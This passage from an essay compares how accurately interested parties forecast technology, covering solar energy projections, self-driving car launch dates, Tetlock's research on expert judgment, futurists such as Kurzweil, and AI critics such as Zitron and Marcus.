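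Teske argues that the Agency's scenarios consistently favour futures that cause little disruption to the fossil fuel industry. The errors he describes fit this argument, since the Agency overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture and underestimated renewables. But the same errors could come from a habit of assuming that the energy system will change slowly. People can also overestimate carbon capture without having a stake in fossil fuels, as participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament did. They overestimated green hydrogen too. A general bias towards fossil fuels would probably also have inflated the Agency's projections of total energy demand, but these were largely accurate. Teske has a stake in this argument himself, since he wrote the rival scenarios.

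People often call an institution disinterested when it makes no money from the outcome, and the Agency meets that standard. They may also mean that it doesn't take sides among the governments it serves, and the Agency can achieve this by taking each government's stated policies at face value. But if governments keep strengthening their support for solar power, this method produces numbers that are too low year after year, because the scenario always leaves out the next round of policies.

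A stricter meaning is that an institution wants the right answer, whatever it is. Kunda's review suggests that people reason more carefully when they expect to have to justify their judgements. The Agency weakened this pressure on itself by insisting that its scenarios were not predictions, while still promoting the *Outlook* as "The gold standard of energy analysis". EPIA and Greenpeace had a much clearer stake in solar power, yet they published a table of their own past errors.

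### A better model or a convenient bias?

Greenpeace's solar projections don't seem to have come from the falling cost of panels, though that would have been a good reason to expect rapid growth. Teske and colleagues used experience curves to project costs, but panels cost $1,776 per kilowatt in 2020 in both of their scenarios, even though the advanced one had 31% more of them. The extra growth came from the advanced scenario's stricter emissions target and from the renewable industry's own market projections.

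Greenpeace's explanation, quoted by Motherboard, is that it had carefully monitored renewable energy markets and production capacity since the mid-1990s. This is plausible for panels, since someone who knew how many factories companies were building had good reason to doubt that sales would stop growing. *Solar Generation 6* was also much more accurate about the 2010 market than earlier editions were. But Greenpeace, using similar methods and industry sources, expected 225 GW of concentrated solar power by 2020.

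Greenpeace was right to reject the Agency's assumption of flat growth. But its success with panels seems to reflect a general optimism about renewable energy that happened to suit one technology, more than a better way of telling which technologies would succeed. A reader in 2010 who ignored Greenpeace because of its cause would have badly underestimated solar panels, but one who trusted it because the Agency was too cautious would have expected concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors in deserts, to become a huge industry. Either reader could have done better by checking how much each technology had already grown. In 2007 the world had about 6 GW of panels, whose price had more than halved between 1990 and 2001, and only about 1 GW of concentrated solar power.

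## Self-driving cars: the dates companies promised

Promises about self-driving cars are more like the robotics founder's launch date than solar projections are, because each company was predicting when its own product would be ready. Several large companies gave dates for nearly the same milestone, and most of those dates have passed.

Engineers grade automated driving by level. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. At level 4, the car needs no driver within a limited area or in suitable conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. A robotaxi is a taxi that works at level 4. Companies usually test robotaxis with an employee in the car who can stop it.

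### What the companies promised

General Motors (GM) owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and Waymo began as Google's self-driving project. Electrek (2016) reprinted the press release with Ford's promise.

| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2015 | The project's leader, Chris Urmson, wanted to make sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Missed |
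| Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Missed; customers' own Teslas still need a supervising driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021" | Never launched |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "Without the need for a single touch" | Missed |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022 |
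| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 1,500 Jaguars by May 2025 |
| Waymo, May 2018 | A driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year | Began in December with safety drivers; opened to the public without them in October 2020 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | First rides without an employee in the car in January 2026 |
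| Tesla, July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | Missed |

Every company missed its date. Waymo's first paid rides with no employee in the car came nearly two years after the end of the promised year, Cruise's two and a half years after, and Tesla's five. Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) lists 18 that should have come true by the end of 2025, and none did. Brooks chose the predictions to illustrate the hype, and he judges them strictly. But if the executives had been as likely to name a date too late as too early, about nine of the 18 should have come true. These weren't 18 independent tests, because the same technical problems delayed everyone.

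### Musk's driving predictions

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who has also made confident predictions about artificial intelligence, kept naming dates after 2020. The next table compares some of them with January 2026, when Tesla first carried passengers in Austin without an employee in the car. This comparison favors Musk, because in several of the predictions he promised far more than a few taxis in one city.

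| When Musk made the prediction | Date he gave | How early it was |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | End of 2017 | 8 years |
| November 2018 | 2019 | 6 years |
| April 2019 | 2020 | 5 years |
| January 2021 | 2021 | 4 years |
| April 2022 | 2022 | 3 years |
| May 2023 | 2023 | 2 years |
| October 2024 | 2025, in Texas and California | 3 weeks in Texas; California still has safety drivers |

The errors shrink, but they would for anyone who said "this year" or "next year" every year until the event happened, so the trend doesn't show that Musk was learning. Such predictions carry almost no information about the date, because the speaker would have made them whether the technology was one year away or eight.

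Musk's record also shows a problem with correcting a promoter's dates by adding the usual delay. Until a project is finished, its missed deadlines give only a minimum for the error. In April 2019, a listener could see that Musk's 2015 prediction was already off by 16 months. Driverless Teslas didn't exist yet, so she couldn't know that it would end up off by eight years.

Musk's predictions have been more accurate for events a few months away. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, as he had said in January that it would. He had promised there would be no employee in the car, but one sat in the front passenger seat. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, began slowly but on schedule in April 2026. In April 2025 he predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026, but by December 4, 2026, Tesla had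 registered 1,958 driverless cars in Texas, its main market.

### Did caution go with success?

The people running these companies all stood to gain if investors and customers believed them, but their companies fared very differently.

Waymo now looks cautious by comparison. Brooks notes that it promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It promised five more cities for 2026, and by September it was operating in all five, as well as in Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But in 2018 it talked of a million trips a day. In October 2026 it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 71,000 a day.

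Its later reliability may result from its success. A company that already runs taxis in five cities can open in a sixth by repeating what it did before, whereas Tesla in 2019 was predicting when it would solve a problem that nobody had solved. Ford's prediction was wrong even though the company sounded cautious. When its chief executive, Mark Fields, announced the 2021 date, he said, "We're not in a race to be first" (Sage and Lienert, 2016, *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*).

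Cruise missed its date by less than Tesla did, and Brooks credits it with the first regular service in the downtown of a major city. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks says Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about such problems. GM suspended the service that year and disbanded it in December 2024. How Cruise handled bad news was a more serious warning than its missed date, and judging the company by its promised dates would not have revealed it.

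We can't tell from four companies whether cautious firms generally do better. The companies' actions were a better guide than the dates they promised. Waymo was testing cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat by late 2017, eight years before Tesla carried passengers that way.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that Waymo served 14 major cities, and in October its parent company's chief executive said the number was 15. Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for each area. They include more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and the ten largest fleets total at least 3,600.

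Tesla runs taxis without an employee on board in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Its cars had driven over 3.3 million miles this way by October. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo's lead at 200 million miles in September. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August.

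Tesla has more driverless cars registered in Texas than Waymo does. But IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Waymo had 1,321 cars registered in Texas in mid-November, while Bloomberg's September estimates suggest that only about 500 were in service. Waymo's fleet may have grown between those months, which would explain some of the difference, but registrations probably overstate how many cars both companies have in service.

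We also don't know whether the business will be profitable. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, but its cars were empty for nearly half the miles they drove.

### A sceptic's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, published his own predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel in response to what he saw as an immense amount of hype. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) recalls that the press and the public also expected truck drivers' jobs to disappear soon. So people with no shares in these companies were also too optimistic, though many probably got their ideas from the companies.

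| Brooks's 2018 prediction for the US | His date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major city | 2021 or later | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities | 2025 or later | Correct; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of new car sales | 2027 or later | Almost certainly correct; under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 or later | Open |
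| Driverless taxis that stop almost anywhere, in part of a major city | 2032 or later | Wrong; Waymo offered this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | Between 2027 and 2031 | Open, but no city seems to be planning it |

Brooks was far closer than the executives on how quickly driverless taxis would spread. He thinks he was, if anything, a little too optimistic overall, and his predictions about electric cars and driving bans support that. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so choosing a later year makes it safer. The executives' dates could fail only if the event came late, so we can't compare the two success rates directly.

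Brooks's clearest mistake was about San Francisco. He acknowledges that Waymo's service looks and feels like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. He adds that Waymo hasn't delivered what the industry promised, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. During a power cut in December 2025, for example, Waymo's cars asked for human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. This is a fair point about the technology, but he doesn't apply it consistently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agrees to count services with remote help towards his prediction about 50 cities. By the same standard, his 2032 date was eight years too late. The disputed prediction in the table also depends on definitions, since Waymo opened a driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix three months before 2021.

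In that mid-2026 update, Brooks declared the 50-city prediction correct 18 months before its deadline. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten in 2026, and thought it couldn't then grow fivefold in a single year. Waymo had reached 15 by October, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold to reach 50. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

Brooks was worse at judging Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", and that taxis without steering wheels were "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla began carrying paying passengers in such taxis eight months later. Musk's record gave Brooks good reason to ignore Musk's dates, but he seems to have also treated that record as evidence that Tesla would fail.

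He has stakes of his own, having founded several robotics companies, including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Robust.AI republishes his January 2026 scorecard on its website, and his mid-2026 update contrasts Waymo's dependence on remote staff with Robust.AI's own warehouse robots, which he says "just work". He also has a reputation as a realist to protect. But he has spent 50 years in the field and has sold robots that work in factories and homes, so he knows how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. His interests don't all favor the same conclusion, and readers can use the scorecard to check his errors without guessing at his motives.

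### Why a company's date is a poor guide to its beliefs

Ford's 2016 announcement served several purposes. The same press release said Ford would double its Silicon Valley staff and had invested in or was working with four start-ups. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*, BMW and Volvo were also aiming for 2021, and nearly three dozen companies were working on the technology. If Ford had said 2026, investors, and engineers choosing between job offers, might have concluded that it was behind, and rivals would have had less reason to worry.

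Tesla's dates also helped sell cars. It charged buyers thousands of dollars for its "Full Self-Driving" package, and Brooks thinks many paid because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis soon. Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes a court as observing that the company reaches customers through its website and channels such as Musk's personal Twitter account. A remark from Musk could therefore be a forecast, an advertisement and a deadline for his engineers.

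A deadline that employees have an even chance of meeting may not push them very hard, so a manager might choose one they will probably miss. Many of the dates also came with conditions. In June 2016, Musk thought the technology was less than two years away but that regulators would need at least another year. To find out what he believed, a listener would have needed to ask for a probability and, preferably, see what the company was telling people it wasn't selling to.

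### Forecasts and misleading statements in court

When a US company's forecast turns out to be wrong, investors who sue for fraud must show that it was false or misleading when the company made it, and that the speaker intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless. An executive who sincerely believed the forecast out of wishful thinking will therefore usually win.

Investors sued Tesla over what Musk said between 2019 and 2023 about automated driving. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that most of the statements were legally protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false at the time. The Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) upheld the dismissal. The appeals judges considered at least four of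 Musk's eight statements about dates opinions, and said the investors hadn't adequately alleged that he didn't believe them.

The investors pointed to Tesla's correspondence with California's Department of Motor Vehicles to show that the company had said something different in public. The judges agreed that Tesla had been "equivocal" with the regulator about reaching full autonomy by the end of the year, but the company hadn't called Musk's date impossible. It had explained that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". This suggests that the company was less confident than Musk sounded, but it doesn't show that he was lying.

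The judges also held that Musk's financial motive, even combined with the other evidence, wasn't enough to show intent. He had sold many shares, but he might have needed the money to buy Twitter. The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). In 2021 it had rejected a similar claim about Tesla's goal of making 5,000 cars a week, even though factory staff had told Musk the goal was unreasonable (Davis Polk, *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*).

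Tesla did worse when the claim was about what its cars could already do. The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because the cars couldn't operate without a driver when Tesla advertised them and still couldn't. The judge who heard the case wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). In February 2026 Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its California sales licence by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state. It had already added "Supervised" to the name of its driving package.

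Customers have sued Tesla over another claim about the present, its October 2016 statement that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves. According to CPM Legal's *Court Certifies Damages and Injunctive Relief Classes Against Tesla*, a summary by the customers' lawyers, Tesla has upgraded the hardware several times since, and Musk admitted in 2024 that customers who had bought the self-driving package might need new equipment. A judge let the customers sue as a group in August 2025, but an appeals court reversed that decision on October 16, 2026 (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that the customers had all seen the statement. The court didn't decide whether the statement was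 true.

### Being late and being wrong

The missed dates are strong evidence that companies name dates that are too early, but much weaker evidence about whether the technology would ever work. Suppose that in 2019 a listener was 70% confident that driverless taxis would eventually work. If they never could, a company promising them for 2020 was certain to miss its date. If they eventually would, the company might still have had a 90% chance of missing, because companies in this field are so optimistic. Since a miss was almost equally likely in both cases, it should lower her confidence only to about 68%.

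Some commentators drew a much stronger conclusion. In January 2024, soon after Cruise stopped operating, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics of driverless taxis as "ultimately validated". Waymo was already running a driverless service, which has since expanded to 15 cities.

Some claims were wrong about more than timing. Tesla said its 2016 cars had all the hardware needed to drive themselves, but it seems they could never have done so without new parts. No company has a level 5 car. Ford correctly predicted that robotaxis would work, but it did not build them as it had said it would.

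Investors had to be right about the company and the date as well as the technology. GM expected robotaxis to work in dense cities, and they now do, but it spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before closing it.

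## Futurists, pundits and critics: allegiance against style of reasoning

Brooks and the car executives all had something to gain or lose from their forecasts, so something else must explain why Brooks was much closer on how fast driverless taxis would spread. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected evidence for about twenty years on what separates good forecasters from bad ones, and concluded that how people reason matters more than which side they are on.

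### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock began tracking the accuracy of political experts' predictions because the experts never seemed to admit they were wrong. When events went against them, they said that they would be proved right later. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarizing one of his talks, quotes him as saying that partisans of every kind have "occasional bouts of ideologically induced insanity". He recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. According to WNYC Studios, he asked them about their own fields and about fields they knew less well.

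Counts of their forecasts differ. The Long Now Foundation gives 28,000, while the book-trading site PaperBackSwap gives 82,361 in its description of *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book in which Tetlock published his results. Both can be right, because experts typically answered a question by giving a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. About 27,500 questions would produce 82,361 probabilities.

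Tetlock measured the experts' calibration and their discrimination, meaning how far they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. On average they did only slightly better than chance, and knowing a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that they did worse than simple rules that assume recent trends will continue, and much worse than sophisticated statistical models.

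Among the experts Tetlock studied, liberals and conservatives forecast about equally well, and so did optimists and pessimists about economic growth. Their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and more readily see how the opposite outcome could happen. Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination.

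One reason is that foxes changed their minds more. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that after a surprising event, foxes adjusted their confidence in a theory about 59% as far as their earlier statements implied they should, while hedgehogs adjusted theirs 19% as far. If confidence should have fallen from 80% to 40%, a fox's would have fallen to about 56% and a hedgehog's to about 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Foxes were also less likely to misremember their old forecasts as better than they were.

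Liberals and conservatives were equally accurate on average, which shows that neither side's loyalties did more harm than the other's. But the averages would also match if both sides' loyalties had done equal harm. To rule that out, we would need to compare committed people with uncommitted ones, and that comparison is less reassuring. The worst long-range forecasts in Tetlock's study came from hedgehogs with extreme views who were predicting events in their own fields. According to PaperBackSwap, the experts with the biggest media profiles also did especially badly. Perhaps producers prefer guests with one bold idea, or perhaps fame makes people reluctant to drop the idea that made them famous, in which case their style of reasoning is partly a result of their stake in that idea.

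Foxes were good at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of hedgehogs, that foxes win by being timid, since a forecaster who always stays near the middle avoids large errors but can't separate the two kinds of event well. Hedgehogs may still be more useful to someone who would rather hear ten false alarms than miss one revolution. When Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for such arguments, the foxes' lead narrowed but didn't disappear.

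The finding that experts did poorly on average is less secure. Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers, so his results don't show how much experts know about easier ones. He has also become less pessimistic. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says his later work with superforecasters showed that it is possible to find and train talented forecasters in ways he hadn't known about. His study of politics also may not apply to technology, where people who understand how a product works might have a larger advantage.

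### Well-known futurists

In 2022, Dan Luu, a programmer who had worked at Google, graded technology predictions as written. To avoid choosing people for their records, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu marked a prediction wrong if it came true ten years late, and excluded statements that something "may" happen because nothing could contradict them. All the futurists did badly, so Luu added some people remembered as good forecasters, and acknowledged that choosing them this way could bias the comparison.

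| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | A Wikipedia list of his predictions | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | The first part of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | A 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 bets, by Caplan's own count | 100% |

Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote best-sellers about the future, were mostly too vague to score.

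Luu found that the futurists relied on one or two big ideas, such as ever-faster progress in computing, and had only a "cocktail party" understanding of the subjects they applied them to. Dixon, for example, correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. The better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and judged their own mistakes harshly. Yegge, for instance, thought that readers discussing an earlier review of his predictions had marked him too generously.

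Luu had written almost all of the analysis before reading Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, and found that the two largely agreed. The agreement is encouraging, but Luu already knew how the futurists' predictions had turned out when judging their reasoning, and it is hard not to find faults in an argument that led to a wrong answer. Tetlock's evidence is stronger because he measured thinking style with a questionnaire.

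Luu looked at pessimists only briefly, but they seemed no more accurate than optimists. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", much as Musk kept postponing his predicted date for driverless Teslas.

Some of the most impressive forecasters Luu reviewed had an enormous stake in the outcome. A legal case against Microsoft made public memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other executives discussed the future of the internet. They expected the web browser to become a platform more important than any operating system and foresaw how Microsoft might fail to control it. The memos gave few dates, so Luu didn't calculate a score for them. The executives badly wanted Microsoft to win, but they were writing to colleagues who would act on what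 they read, and a flattering forecast could have seriously harmed the company.

Microsoft's Steve Ballmer later said publicly that the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining significant market share. Luu cites this as proof that people with excellent information still make bad predictions. The remark could also have been salesmanship, since Ballmer was talking about a rival's product.

### Kurzweil's 86%

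Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. His business partner Peter Diamandis breaks this down as 115 of 147 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or off by a year or two. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and found 7% of the predictions correct, or 11% with some borderline cases included.

Other outsiders have rated Kurzweil's accuracy higher than Luu did, though none comes close to 86%. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher, recruited volunteers to grade predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the predictions for 2009 split roughly evenly between right and wrong, and slightly more than a tenth were impossible to decide. Armstrong thought this pretty good for ten-year forecasts, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". The predictions for 2019 did much worse, with more than half graded strongly wrong in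 Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

Even a single set of ratings can produce different scores. The volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). If we count every rating separately, 12% are "true". Luu objects that this total means little because volunteers chose which predictions to skip. Luu instead averages the ratings for each prediction, which leaves only 3 of the 105 as "true", or about 3%. But averaging also pushes predictions towards the middle of the scale. If three volunteers rate a prediction 1 and a fourth rates it 4, the average is 1.75, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also leaves only 32 of the 105 as "false", so Luu's method counts fewer of Kurzweil's predictions as failures too.

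Kurzweil's income gave him a reason to prefer the 86% figure. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision. One was Singularity University, which he founded with Diamandis and which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. But he was already predicting ever-faster progress in a book published in 1990, long before the courses existed, so his stake in them can't explain where the belief came from. A financial motive is harder to rule out for his prediction of a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, because he had founded a company to build one in 1982.

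A careful reader could have found problems in his reasoning without knowing any of this. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual yearly gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of speeding up.

Strict grading hides the fact that Kurzweil sometimes foresaw a technology but got its date wrong. Luu marked his forecast of a translating telephone wrong because it was due in the early 2000s, but phones that translate calls have since gone on sale. His best-known forecast, that computers will match human intelligence by 2029, is still open and looks far less extravagant now than it did in 1999. His books might have been a fairly good guide to which technologies to watch, though a reader who planned a business around his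 dates would have lost money.

### Ed Zitron, a critic with an audience

Ed Zitron, one of the most widely quoted people arguing that AI is a bubble, has acquired a stake in AI's failure that resembles a founder's stake in its success. He runs a public relations firm, and Longreads (2025) describes its clients as mostly technology companies, including some in AI. He said in a Wired profile, quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), that his attacks on the industry hadn't cost the firm any business. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) writes that by August 2026 he had nearly 115,000 subscribers, and that his podcast and a newsletter costing $70 a year had become his business.

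Zitron's predictions have done poorly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu collected them, compared them with what happened, and worked through one example in detail. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, Meta's revenue rose 22% to $201 billion and its operating profit rose 20%. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 30% higher than a year earlier. Google's parent company and Microsoft, which Zitron also named, grew by 15% and 17% in 2025.

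Luu concedes that a company can be dying without having died, so the growth figures don't strictly refute Zitron. The larger problem is Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, even though Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. Even a real decline of that size would not have put the whole company in danger.

Zitron made other predictions that were easier to check. He expected Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, to sell cheaply, and thought even $10 billion implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026. He also said that the AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026". In September, Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* noted that Luu had documented misses up to November 2025. Most of the later predictions that Luu saw either couldn't be proved wrong or weren't due yet.

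His technical claims have turned out to be his least accurate. The forum user simianwords quotes him as writing in 2024 that AI was "approaching the limits of transformer-based architecture", the design behind today's language models. He has also been wrong about the present, writing in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

Zitron's financial argument is more credible than his dates. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks Zitron is right that AI companies may never earn enough to pay for their commitments, and that unused data centres could damage the wider financial system. Shares in several AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. If that becomes a crash, we should say of Zitron, as we did of the car companies, that he was right about the event but too early. A crash would not excuse his claims about Meta or Cursor.

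Luu anticipated the objection that only self-interested people defend AI. Luu doesn't work for an AI company or a supplier to one, and once failed a phone interview with an AI lab. Luu owns AI shares only through index funds and a few early-stage investments, which are weighted away from AI. Luu does have a reputational stake, having argued since 2015 that people underestimate AI's ability to replace workers. Readers can check Meta's revenue without weighing these interests.

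Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked him about wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. In his manifesto, he concedes that AI can do more than it used to and is useful for small pieces of work, but he expects little further improvement over the next year.

### Gary Marcus on technology and on money

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, has criticized the technical foundations of AI for much longer than Zitron. He also has a newsletter and a reputation that depends on AI's limits, but his record is more mixed.

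Marcus has long warned that language models make things up, and they still do. In *A brief update*, he lists other warnings that came true, including AI-generated misinformation and deaths linked to chatbots, both of which he predicted in December 2022. Disney's lawsuit over AI images cited his work on how image generators copy copyrighted characters. He chose these examples himself, but the claims were specific, and some people had told him that companies could easily fix the copying.

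In a broader count, davegoldblatt (2026) used ChatGPT and Claude to score 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts, and also found him right more often than wrong. He did best on specific technical criticisms. The scoring depends on the accuracy of models made by two of the companies he criticizes most, although that makes a verdict in his favour more credible. The count also stops in March 2026, before AI's largest successes in mathematics.

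Marcus badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, forecast that this progress would be dramatic. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems. Anyone who discounted Schmidt's forecast because of his investments and trusted Marcus because he was an academic would have been wrong.

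A month after Schmidt's forecast, OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, wrote that the backlash was "validating" Marcus. That verdict was premature, as it had been when people declared the sceptics of driverless taxis right.

When OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its method or failure rate. He said the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might work only where a computer can check the answers. These are good questions, and much more cautious than "pure fantasy".

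Marcus's financial predictions began in August 2023 with an article asking whether generative AI would "turn out to be a dud". He expected companies to use such similar methods that none could keep a lead, which would bring price wars and thin profits. In November 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argued that this had happened. Prices had fallen, competition had grown and "profits remain elusive", apart from one profitable quarter at Anthropic. Nvidia's shares had fallen by 29% in six months, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, by 54%. Marcus admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

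On profits, the evidence so far supports Marcus. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reported in September that spending on AI far exceeded revenue. The spending averages 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroads took. But "dud" suggests that few people would pay for the product, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. As Marcus predicted, high costs and fierce competition have kept profits thin, even though demand is very strong. Amazon also lost money for years while its sales grew, so we can't yet tell whether the AI companies' losses are temporary or a sign that the business doesn't work.

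Marcus has done more than most critics to make some of his forecasts checkable. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) describes how he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet against predictions of superhuman AI. Musk didn't respond either time. In 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also agreed on ten tasks to test how capable AI will be at the end of 2027.

### Grading vague predictions

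All these audits depend on which statements someone counts as predictions. Suppose a pundit has made 100 statements about the future, of which 20 were clearly right, 30 clearly wrong and 50 too vague to judge. Three people could check every statement and still reach different scores. An admirer who counts the vague ones as right gives 70%, an opponent who counts them as wrong gives 20%, and someone who ignores them gives 40%.

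Graders also disagree about what a good score is. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, looked at the long-range predictions of three science fiction writers and judged their record "fine". Isaac Asimov got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark. Luu objects that Karnofsky left out near misses, which are still misses, and that some of the supposed predictions were only questions. Luu also notes that Karnofsky used these records to defend his own long-range forecasts, so he also had a stake in the grades.

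A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Caplan won all 23 of his bets partly by waiting for other people to say something unlikely and then betting against it. The State of AI Report (2026), which an AI investor publishes every year, makes bolder predictions about specific events. It scores its own predictions for 2018 to 2024 as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a strict hit rate of 53%. Someone who had predicted that none of those events would happen might have scored nearly as well without telling readers anything useful. A comparison group would help show how hard the predictions were, but none of Luu's audits has one.

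Self-assessments are even weaker evidence. Marcus gave himself seven out of seven for his 2024 predictions, an even better score than Kurzweil's. One prediction was that companies' lasting adoption of AI would be "modest", which could describe almost any level of use.

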